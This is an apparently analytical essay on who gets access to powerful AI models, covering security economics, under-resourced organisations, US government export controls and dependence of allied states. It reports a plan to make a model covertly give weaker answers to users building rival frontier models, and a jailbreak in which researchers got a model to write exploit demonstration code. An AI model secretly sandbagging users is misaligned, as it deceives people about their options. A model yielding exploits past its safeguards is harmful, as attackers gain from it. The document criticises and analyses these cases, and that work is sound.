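- **Weakest link.** The least effort matters, as when attackers climb the wall at its lowest point. A network is like this if one supplier's unpatched machine lets an intruder into all the others.
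- **Best shot.** The greatest effort matters, as when a city has several walls and only the highest counts. Finding a particular flaw in shared software comes close, since one capable finder is enough.

In Varian's model, each party *i* gains a value *vᵢ* if the system works and pays *cᵢ* for each unit of its effort *xᵢ*. The system works with probability *P(F)*, where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the parties' efforts, so each party's expected payoff is *P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ*. A party stops adding effort when its own gain from one more unit no longer covers the cost, and it ignores what the others would gain.

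When security depends on everyone's combined effort or on the single best effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others benefit without contributing. This mostly helps a small clinic, because a cloud company with a restricted model and millions of customers has a very high ratio and will look for flaws in software that the clinic also uses.

But the company stops too early. Suppose each unit of effort cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion, so that *P* = 1 − e^(−F). The company stops when the chance of failure has fallen to *c/v*, where *c* is the cost of a unit of effort and *v* is the value to each user of avoiding failure. Ten equally exposed users who could agree on how much effort to make and share the cost would continue until the chance fell to *c/(10v)*. If *v* is ten times *c*, the company accepts a 10% chance of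 failure where the group would want 1%. The company ignores nine tenths of the benefit of its effort, as Lojack buyers did.

When a system is only as reliable as its weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of reliability for everyone, because extra effort by the others is wasted. If costs differ between parties, adding more parties makes this kind of system less reliable, but it makes a system that depends on everyone's total effort more reliable. Giving the best models to a few large organisations is therefore a sensible way to find flaws in shared code. It does much less to get patches installed, because that depends on the organisations least able to install them.

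Varian also adds an attacker, who pays *d* for each unit of effort and gains *w* if the system fails. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit, *c/v*, is lower than the attacker's, *d/w*, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter an attack. If it is higher, the defender has to do everything it can and still faces attacks. A clinic with no security staff has a high *c*. It may have been safe so far because *d* was also high, since a skilled criminal would not spend weeks on a small ransom. Even if the clinic's own costs and benefits stay the same, AI that lowers *d* can push the attacker's ratio below the clinic's and expose it to attacks.

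### Organisations that cannot use the help

Murphy and Stone call organisations like this clinic "trailing-edge". They run old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. Some have assumed that nobody would bother to attack them, which was reasonable until now. These weaknesses are common. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

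Large organisations can also fail to protect themselves, even when a patch is available. On March 6, 2017, the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw. The US government alerted Equifax, a large credit reporting agency with a security department. Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on May 13 and went unnoticed for another 76 days, taking records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems.

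Some organisations want to install a patch but cannot. The fix for Heartbleed in 2014 was simple, but many industrial controllers and network devices contained the faulty code, and their owners had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. This took weeks, and owners never received an update if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

Hospitals, utilities and ports have further constraints. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a regulated hospital needs staff who can supervise a new tool and introduce it without disrupting care. Hospitals compete for these staff with banks that pay more, and training more could take years. Local governments face a similar problem, and their losses can far exceed what an attacker hopes to gain. Baltimore refused to pay a ransom of about $76,000 in 2019, and the attack cost the city an estimated $18 million.

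The volunteers who maintain free software know their code well, but Murphy and Stone warn that an attacker with enough money to spend on AI might come to understand parts of it better than they do. A maintainer who receives 200 accurate reports of flaws in a week may also be worse off than one who receives five, at least until somebody has time to fix them.

A clinic with one part-time technician would gain almost nothing from permission to prompt Mythos, because it lacks the staff to act on the model's findings. Restricting access therefore does the clinic little direct harm. The clinic is affected mainly by whether its software suppliers and security contractor have access.

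AI can do some of the missing work, so "useless" goes too far. Murphy and Stone think it could keep an up-to-date list of an organisation's machines, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application, and could identify flaws that do not affect a given system and need no action. But every organisation's network is different, so somebody has to connect the tool to it and pay to keep it running. Cloud services and programs that update themselves avoid much of this work, so the argument applies most strongly to old equipment that an organisation runs itself.

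Anthropic has tried to reach people who lack money or staff. In August 2026, it announced the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help maintainers secure open-source software. The fund pays for patching flaws in widely used projects, for scanning and patching methods that other projects can copy, and for changes that rule out whole classes of attack. It was to start with a few large pilot grants.

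The fund provides credits for using Claude. Credits help where projects lack computing power, or where the model can write and test repairs well enough to save maintainers time, but they don't give volunteers an income. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. That money can pay for people, but it is only about a ninth of the size of the new fund.

The wider Cyber Verification Program helps people who have the skills but lacked permission. An independent researcher or a two-person security firm can use Defense Access to check suspected flaws for clients who can't do it themselves. The clinic benefits more from Anthropic's work with security companies to run Mythos 5 inside products that hospitals and utilities already use. Its technician then needs no expertise in prompting, though someone must still decide whether to install the patches the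 model suggests.

Commercial interest alone may not spread defensive AI much further. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that security companies have little reason to build products for hospitals and utilities, a small and fragmented group of customers. They cite a US government health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* adds that duties to shareholders may limit what AI developers preparing to go public can spend on other people's security. It recommends that the government pay where the companies will not.

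### Large security firms and start-ups

If a small security firm could use a restricted model but cannot get it, competitors with access can offer tests that it cannot. Firms in the early programmes also had months to learn how the model fails, redesign their products around it and tell customers about it before anyone else could use it. Membership may also help them win business, since a buyer who cannot judge security products may take a developer's approval as a sign of quality.

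A short lead can have lasting effects if customers sign long contracts. Suppose security contracts last three years and renewals are spread evenly, so a sixth of customers choose a supplier in any six months. If chosen firms got a defensive model six months before their rivals and won all of those contracts, they would keep a sixth of the market for three years, even though their rivals would by then have the model too. If another restricted model then appeared, they could win the next sixth as well.

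Developers also compete with the firms they approve. Anthropic sells its own scanning product, Claude Security, at the normal price for using the model. A start-up that sells code scanning needs its rival's permission to offer the same quality and pays that rival for every scan.

The effect may be milder, because a start-up can build on publicly available general models, which already find many flaws, or buy from another developer. Anthropic also invited any company that makes security products to register interest in using Mythos 5. The models may even help small firms most, because large firms owed part of their advantage to employing scarce experts whose work a model can now do.

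### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Companies that build their own AI models face a more direct restriction. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026, it began to enforce this ban in a way users could not see.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and safety. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a controversial passage about requests for help with developing frontier language models, including work on training systems or AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well than it could. To weaken its answers, Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal calculations or make small changes to its parameters. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic,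 from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The Council on Foreign Relations describes the limit as aimed at users suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology, but this confuses two safeguards. One blocked distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, and users could see when it took effect. The other was hidden from users and applied to people building frontier models, whether or not they were copying Claude.

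Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling" and the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others. He thought the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow.

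Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once and apologised. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it had hidden the safeguard because it wanted to release the model quickly. Users can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests by mistake. From that week, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user.

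Keeping the limit secret did harm that an open refusal would not have done, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the idea was bad, the model was weak or Anthropic had interfered. Even people the limit never affected had reason to doubt their results. Lovett and Pettit count deceiving people about their options as interference, so by their definition the policy was interference, and not only the power to interfere that worries republican theorists.

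Making the limit visible dealt with the deception but not with Howard's objection, because Anthropic still restricts this work. The small share of traffic affected does little to weaken that objection, since very few organisations build frontier models and a rule could hinder all of them while affecting only a tiny fraction of requests.

### Reasons for blocking rivals and copies

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) defends the restriction on safety grounds. The company worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It adds that a rule in the terms of service would not stop those unwilling to obey it.

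Developers have both commercial and security reasons to block distillation. A company that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's research without paying for it, and if copying were easy, fewer companies would fund such research. The Council on Foreign Relations calls distillation theft and says the United States has commercial and national security interests in preventing China from doing it. Ee and Kraprayoon list it among the ways hostile states could acquire advanced hacking abilities, and think it is extremely hard to stop. Whoever copies a model may also leave out its safeguards.

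These reasons support a ban on copying better than a ban on all rival development. If Anthropic's only concern were careless developers, it could vet AI builders as it vets security testers, and help those with good safeguards. A ban on every competing model also protects its sales. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that the motive may be partly competitive but considers the restriction legitimate. A company is normally free not to help its competitors. That defence weakens the more the best model speeds up AI research, because exclusive use of each model would then help the leader build the next one sooner.

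### Evidence of harm to competition

The documents show that Anthropic admitted some firms before others, banned the development of competing models and, for about two days, planned to weaken certain answers without telling users. The claims that start-ups lose customers or that rivals fall further behind are plausible inferences from this conduct, but Ball and Howard were reacting to a policy announced the day before, too recently to have affected any market.

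A restriction can hurt a rival firm without reducing competition in the wider market. An AI builder that Anthropic turned away in June could use OpenAI's models, or an open-weight model some months behind the best. The harm would be much greater if every leading developer imposed the same ban. American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, so a single developer's refusal would be hard to challenge unless it helped create or protect a monopoly. An agreement between developers about whom to exclude would attract much more suspicion, even if they made it for safety reasons.

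Sales figures could help to show whether access wins customers. A simple comparison of insiders with outsiders would mislead, because Glasswing began with large firms that might have grown faster anyway. A better test would use the staggered admissions, much as Ayres and Levitt used Lojack's city-by-city arrival. Anthropic admitted some organisations in April, others in June and many more from October. If access wins customers, security firms should start to gain them soon after being admitted, and firms admitted later should not show the same gains before then. The test would still be imperfect, because Anthropic chose whom to admit first.

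If the chosen firms clearly gained customers, it might be because their products had improved or because the developer's approval impressed buyers. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that the government set benchmarks for AI security tools so that buyers can check their performance. If a start-up's product scored as well as a chosen firm's and still lost customers to it, quality could not explain the loss.

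## Discretion over access: governments, developers and dependent states

A start-up that Anthropic turns away can still try OpenAI, but it has far fewer options if the government with authority over both companies decides who may use their models. In June 2026 the US government made such decisions about both companies within two weeks, and one decision cut off users in allied countries overnight.

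### Hubs and chokepoints

A chokepoint is a place that others must pass through to get what they need, such as a strait on a shipping route. Whoever controls it can let friends through, hold up enemies and set terms for everyone else. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) applied the idea to the networks that carry money and information around the world. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where many others already have. Banks arrange transfers through SWIFT, a messaging service, largely because other banks do. Businesses build hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against other states.

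A state can exploit a network hub in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Each requires jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let the government give it orders. The United States and its allies met both requirements for SWIFT. For the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for demanding that they cut off other countries.

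Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI fits this pattern, with a handful of models and the cloud services that deliver them as the hub. The fit is imperfect, because a hospital can change AI models on its own, while a bank can hardly leave SWIFT unless other banks leave too. Farrell and Newman distinguish a hub's power from the simpler case in which one state relies on another for a good and has no substitute. Dependence on AI models is closer to the simpler case, so it could end quickly if an adequate substitute appeared.

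Just Security's June 2026 essay *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* applies the idea to government inside the United States. It argues that the second Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling access to things people need, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules while avoiding Congress and the courts. In the essay's other example, the administration offered universities privileged access to federal money if they accepted new obligations on a wide range of issues.

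### The American controls of summer 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up an official process for reviewing new models. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. Just Security points out that the 30 days come before the partners' access, not before public release as press reports described, and that the public might never get the model.

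The scheme is voluntary, and the order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless warned that companies could come to feel they had to comply with the review periods and the tier of trusted partners. The order also preserves the powers that government departments have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

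On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government directed it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

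The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account, which was that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but CAISI, part of the department that issued the directive, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the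 time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He named them in an annex to his letter and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies were on the list. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

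The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered the government early access to important new models, staff to work beside the government's testers and computing power for its research. The reporting duty creates a limited form of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

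OpenAI had meanwhile finished GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. No US government had made such a request before a release. OpenAI complied on June 26 with a preview for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) said the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

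According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but refused to make it public.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step does. Companies now wait for permission before a major release. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. A company considering a release without permission would have to weigh what happened to Anthropic. Congress has not passed a law creating such a system.

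OpenAI was probably legally free to refuse the request in June, since it was made under a voluntary scheme. But the request came less than two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, and a developer that expects to release several models a year has to consider how officials will treat the next one. The Brennan Center makes a similar point about the 30-day review, after which a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections but would risk a legal and financial backlash.

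The charge is weaker against the directive itself. The Commerce Department does have statutory power over exports, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but they had never used one so broadly. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the government had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export, and that lawyers considered this the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model.

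If that use of the act is lawful, the United States now has a domestic legal means of ordering companies to cut foreigners off from AI, a power Farrell and Newman thought it lacked for the internet. Anthropic complied at once and negotiated, so the legal question remains open. "Licensing without law" fairly describes the pressure on OpenAI. A more accurate complaint about the directive is that officials used a broad law without publishing a standard for when they would use it again.

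The standard matters because it may cover more than hacking. After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He may have meant only that the model was now secure, but a company trying to predict the next decision cannot tell. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users as a condition of release.

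### Two political parties

The Center tests the system with a hypothetical case in which, as an election approaches, the government decides that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not. Republican staff can then use the newest model while Democratic staff wait, and nobody outside the arrangement knows.

The order does little to stop officials from giving early access to only one party. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and a party headquarters doesn't fit either well. But officials could defend admitting one by pointing out that foreign hackers have broken into party computers before, and they would not have to explain why they left out the other.

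The developer helps choose the partners, so it might prevent this by insisting on admitting both political parties or neither. Export controls, the government's strongest known means of pressure, also fit this case badly because they concern foreign nationals and give no clear power to stop an American company from serving American party workers. In June, though, Anthropic's American customers lost access along with everyone else. A developer that fears another shutdown may give in to the government over a single partner.

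The excluded party could also go to court. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, but it doesn't remove constitutional ones, and a federal judge has already ruled against the administration over its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". However, the government made that designation openly, and a party that doesn't know its opponent has the model can't challenge that access in court.

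How much the favoured party would gain depends on what the government holds back. If only exploit-writing is restricted, the other party can hire a security firm that has access and lose little. In the GPT-5.6 preview, however, OpenAI held back the whole model, so for almost two weeks about 20 companies had a better tool for every kind of work. A campaign with a similar head start in late October could use the model to study voters, draft advertisements and search an opponent's record. Nobody knows how many votes that would change, but a small number might decide a close election.

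The Center says the rules allow this but does not claim it has happened. The possibility still matters under Pettit's idea of domination, because a party that knows officials could secretly favour its opponent has a reason to be careful about offending them, even if they never use that power. Republicans would have the same reason under a Democratic president who inherited the arrangement.

### Speed, secrecy and the courts

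A government has good reasons to want some discretion. A dangerous flaw in a released model may need a response within hours, while legislation takes months and ordinary rule-making often takes longer. A public explanation of a jailbreak could teach attackers how to use it. Voters can also remove a president who misuses the power, whereas hardly anyone outside a company can remove its chief executive. When Semafor asked about the June controls, a Commerce spokesman emphasized that the department had dealt with the problem in two weeks.

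Few of the critics deny that a government should be able to stop a release. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. In its June 12 protest, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe models if a statute made the process transparent, fair and clear. The disagreement is mainly about what officials must do after they act.

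The need for speed justifies switching off a model before a court has reviewed the decision, but it does not justify avoiding review altogether. An official can give a judge the reasons a few days later. The judge can read a sensitive report in private, and the public can see a summary once the developer has repaired the fault. Secrecy also weakens the argument that voters can hold officials to account, because voters cannot punish favouritism they have no way of discovering.

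The June directive illustrates what review might have added. If Anthropic's tests were right, a reviewer with access to a few older models could have found within days that the technique exposed very little. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks when Anthropic switched it off. If the tests were wrong, a reasoned decision would have told other developers what to look for in their own models. It could also have settled whether the Pentagon's earlier quarrel with Anthropic played a part, as some observers suspected and allies of the administration denied.

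There is a further problem with relying on elections. The directive was aimed at foreign nationals, who cannot vote in them.

### The company as gatekeeper

Companies are better than the government at publishing their criteria for access. Applicants to Anthropic's lower tiers can find out what to submit, but the government has not published its criteria for a trusted partner. The companies publish much less about access to their strongest models.

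Companies offer weaker appeals than governments do. A firm refused access might persuade the developer to reconsider, but it can't demand an independent hearing, as it could if a public authority denied it a building permit. Competition partly makes up for this because the firm can apply to another developer. Public criticism can also change a company's decision quickly. Anthropic abandoned its hidden limit on Fable 5 within about two days, much faster than the government lifted the export controls. But that limit had angered well-known researchers, and a complaint from a three-person testing firm would attract less attention.

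| | Developer | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Fairly detailed for lower tiers, thin for the strongest models | None for trusted partners; classified tests for models |
| Where a refused applicant can turn | A competing developer | Courts, under laws other than the order |
| Reach of a refusal | The developer's own models | Potentially every American developer |
| Main restraints | Competitors, customers, reputation, antitrust law | Elections, Congress, courts, pressure from industry and allies |

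The biggest difference between a government's refusal and a developer's is how many models it affects. A customer refused by one developer may have to settle for a slightly worse model, but if the government objects, all the leading American models may become unavailable together. Government discretion therefore needs stricter limits than a company's, at least while several companies compete. If only one developer had a model that hospitals needed, its refusal would do nearly as much damage as the government's.

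### Whether two gatekeepers check each other

Having both a company and a government decide who gets access may or may not be safer than having one of them decide alone, depending on how their decisions are combined. Suppose each refuses 10% of honest applicants and accepts 10% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

If applicants need both approvals, only 1% of dangerous ones get in, but 19% of honest ones are refused (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). If either approval is enough, only 1% of honest applicants are refused, but 19% of dangerous ones get in.

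Anthropic and the government jointly review access to the company's top tier, and the order's trusted partners are also jointly selected. So the second gatekeeper is a good check against admitting an attacker, but it makes wrongful exclusion almost twice as common. To protect outsiders, a second body would need the power to overturn a refusal, and neither arrangement is known to give anyone that power.

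The calculation also assumes that the two make independent mistakes, which they won't if they use the same information or want the same result. Just Security suspects they want the same result. The leading developers have staked billions of dollars on AI and would like protection from competitors, while the White House wants control over the technology. A list of trusted partners could give both what they want. The order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Just Security quotes an OpenAI executive who favoured compulsory evaluations, arguing that no lab should decide alone, and reads this as an attempt to borrow the state's legitimacy. It also cites a law firm that advised companies to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners.

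Personal influence can also shape government policy on access. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a new model. According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected that draft over worries about innovation, and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly dropped his opposition after officials cut the period to 30 days. Some developers have also made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him.

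The events of June do not fit well with a theory of simple collusion. The government shut down one leading developer's best product and delayed another's, and both companies objected in public. The order also helps outsiders by directing the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. After June, the relationship between the government and the developers became closer. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Glasswing, and wants the government to base industry-wide rules on this sort of work. A shared scale could have prevented the June dispute, but it would also mean that the largest companies had written the test that smaller ones must pass.

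Developers' interests suggest that they are most likely to collude with governments in excluding competitors. A developer gains when the government excludes a competitor, but it loses sales when the government excludes a hospital or a bank, so it has a reason to argue for wider access for customers. Outsiders can therefore expect some help from developers if they want to buy models, but very little if they want to build them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a public statement in July in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open-weight models as a tool for defenders. The leading closed-model developers did not sign the statement when it first appeared, and two of them were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

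### Allies who lost access

The directive took the newest models away from the foreign organisations that had joined Glasswing only ten days earlier, on June 2. The approvals of June 26 covered American institutions and their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 again that week, but an engineer at a French bank could not. When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic was still consulting the US government about restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, American and foreign.

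Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Semafor had also reported American concern that Mythos had reached partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An ally's access may therefore depend on its firms' business connections as well as its government's relations with Washington.

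Woodward and Rogoyski see three differences between losing access to advanced defensive AI and the ordinary risk of losing a supplier. Access can disappear in days, before any government could buy a replacement. The producing state can restore it selectively, as a reward. And attackers keep whatever they already have, since criminals ignore export controls. A country could lose the best tools for defence while facing attackers whose models are nearly as good.

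Restoring access selectively is also the clearest way to turn a security measure into political power. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued rules that sorted countries into three tiers and gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips and models. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May, before the main obligations took effect. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for an AI partnership. China could do something similar with its own companies' models. According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and all of the 50 top-ranked models come from these two countries.

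### What sovereignty can mean

Woodward and Rogoyski think it is unrealistic for nearly every state to escape this position by building its own frontier model. They cite projections that a single leading model will cost one to three billion dollars by late 2027. The cost keeps growing, so a country that paid once would soon fall behind again. It would also need an experienced research team and a lot of electricity. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

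They prefer to ask which parts of the technology a state controls and what that control costs. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a state could run open-weight or licensed models for its government and essential services on computers within its borders. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million dollars, and independent testing by trained staff costs tens of millions a year. These models would be less capable than frontier models, but a foreign official could not switch them off.

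National control over AI is easy to exaggerate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of the national AI projects in its index had a foreign partner, and that four fifths of those partners were American. A government that moves its records from an American cloud to a national data centre full of American chips mostly replaces one form of dependence on American companies with another.

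Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, so Britain knew more about the model than almost any other foreign government. British users still lost access to it on June 12. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining exposure of a state like Britain is mainly diplomatic, and that it needs assurances about access, which computing power can't replace.

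Middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier developer, might bargain better as a group. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that they are stronger working together. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends four approaches, including specialising in one part of the AI supply chain. The best-known example is the Netherlands, where ASML makes machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. A state with such a chokepoint has something to offer or withhold when another state threatens its access to advanced AI.

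Tiers make such cooperation harder. A country in the top tier risks its place by joining a protest on behalf of those below it, and each lower-tier country may hope to move up by making its own deal. Middle powers would probably have to agree on joint demands before the next interruption, while they still had similar access.

### Whether dependence is tolerable

Most countries already rely on others for medicines, fuel and aircraft without treating each case as an emergency. The June interruption ended in under three weeks, and users fell back on Anthropic's slightly older models, which stayed available throughout. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to oppose another cut-off. Foreign users also continue to benefit from repairs to shared software, whoever makes them. On this view, a small country gains more safety from installing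 patches promptly than from worrying about who controls Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that for a state with little money, a pound spent on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training models.

They do not accept that June was probably an aberration. A government that has used a power once is likely to use it again, and commercial pressure did not prevent the first use. Three weeks might also be a long time during a wave of attacks, and a state cannot know in advance whether the three weeks will coincide with one.

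A second supplier helps less than it seems to if both suppliers answer to the same government. If each of two developers has a 5% chance per year of cutting off a customer for its own reasons, the chance that both do so is 0.05², or 0.25%. If there is also a 5% chance that their government orders both to stop serving foreigners, the chance of losing both rises to about 5.2%, nearly all of it from the government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise using suppliers from different producing states, with an open-weight model as a reserve.

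Open-weight models are a better hedge against losing access than they were a year ago. If they are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, a country that loses its American models loses roughly half a year of progress, which is tolerable for sorting alerts or reviewing code. But the hardware to run them has to be ready in advance. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. At the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for large clusters, that is about two to three million dollars, before electricity and staff. A national government can afford this, and a group of hospitals perhaps could, but a small clinic would have to rely on a system run by one of them.

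The hedge also depends partly on the two states it is meant to guard against. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next generation. In July the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese models. Neither government can recall weights that another country has already downloaded, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store them domestically rather than rely on a website or a foreign cloud service. But stored models go out of date, and a country that could not get newer ones would fall further behind its attackers each month.

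A state that uses a chokepoint gives others a reason to find a way round it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. Together these cost tens of billions of dollars. Dependent states have as strong a motive to escape reliance on American AI as Europe had with GPS, but they are much less likely to manage it by building once, because a frontier model is out of date within months while a navigation system stays useful for many years. In practice, most of them must choose between an open-weight model they can keep and a better American model they may lose access to.

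## Analytic AI and the surveillance of citizens

A state that keeps its access to the best models can use them to monitor its own citizens. The access programmes do little to prevent this, since they mostly restrict hacking. Governments could already fill rooms with letters and telephone records, but until recently somebody had to read them, which protected most citizens because their records were not worth the time.

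East Germany shows how much labour it took to overcome that limit. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of about 16 million, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on even more informers.

### The cost of following someone

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what it costs police to track a person, because high costs protect privacy by limiting surveillance. It starts from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Justice Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", since following a car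 for four weeks would have taken a large team.

An hour of an FBI agent's time cost about $50. Following a driver secretly took about five cars, so that one could always take over whichever way the driver turned, and cost $275 an hour. With a radio beeper on the target's car, two agents in one vehicle could follow it for about $105 an hour. With a GPS device, agents only had to install and remove it, so tracking a car for 28 days cost $0.36 an hour. The cheapest phone company charged police $30 a month to report a customer's location, or about $0.04 an hour.

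Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts should treat a new surveillance technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Beepers pass this test, because following a suspect with five cars costs only about 2.5 times as much. GPS fails it, because it costs nearly one three-hundredth as much as a beeper. Bankston and Soltani admit that the figure of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Police could also cut costs 25-fold without breaking the rule, by making two fivefold cuts a few years apart.

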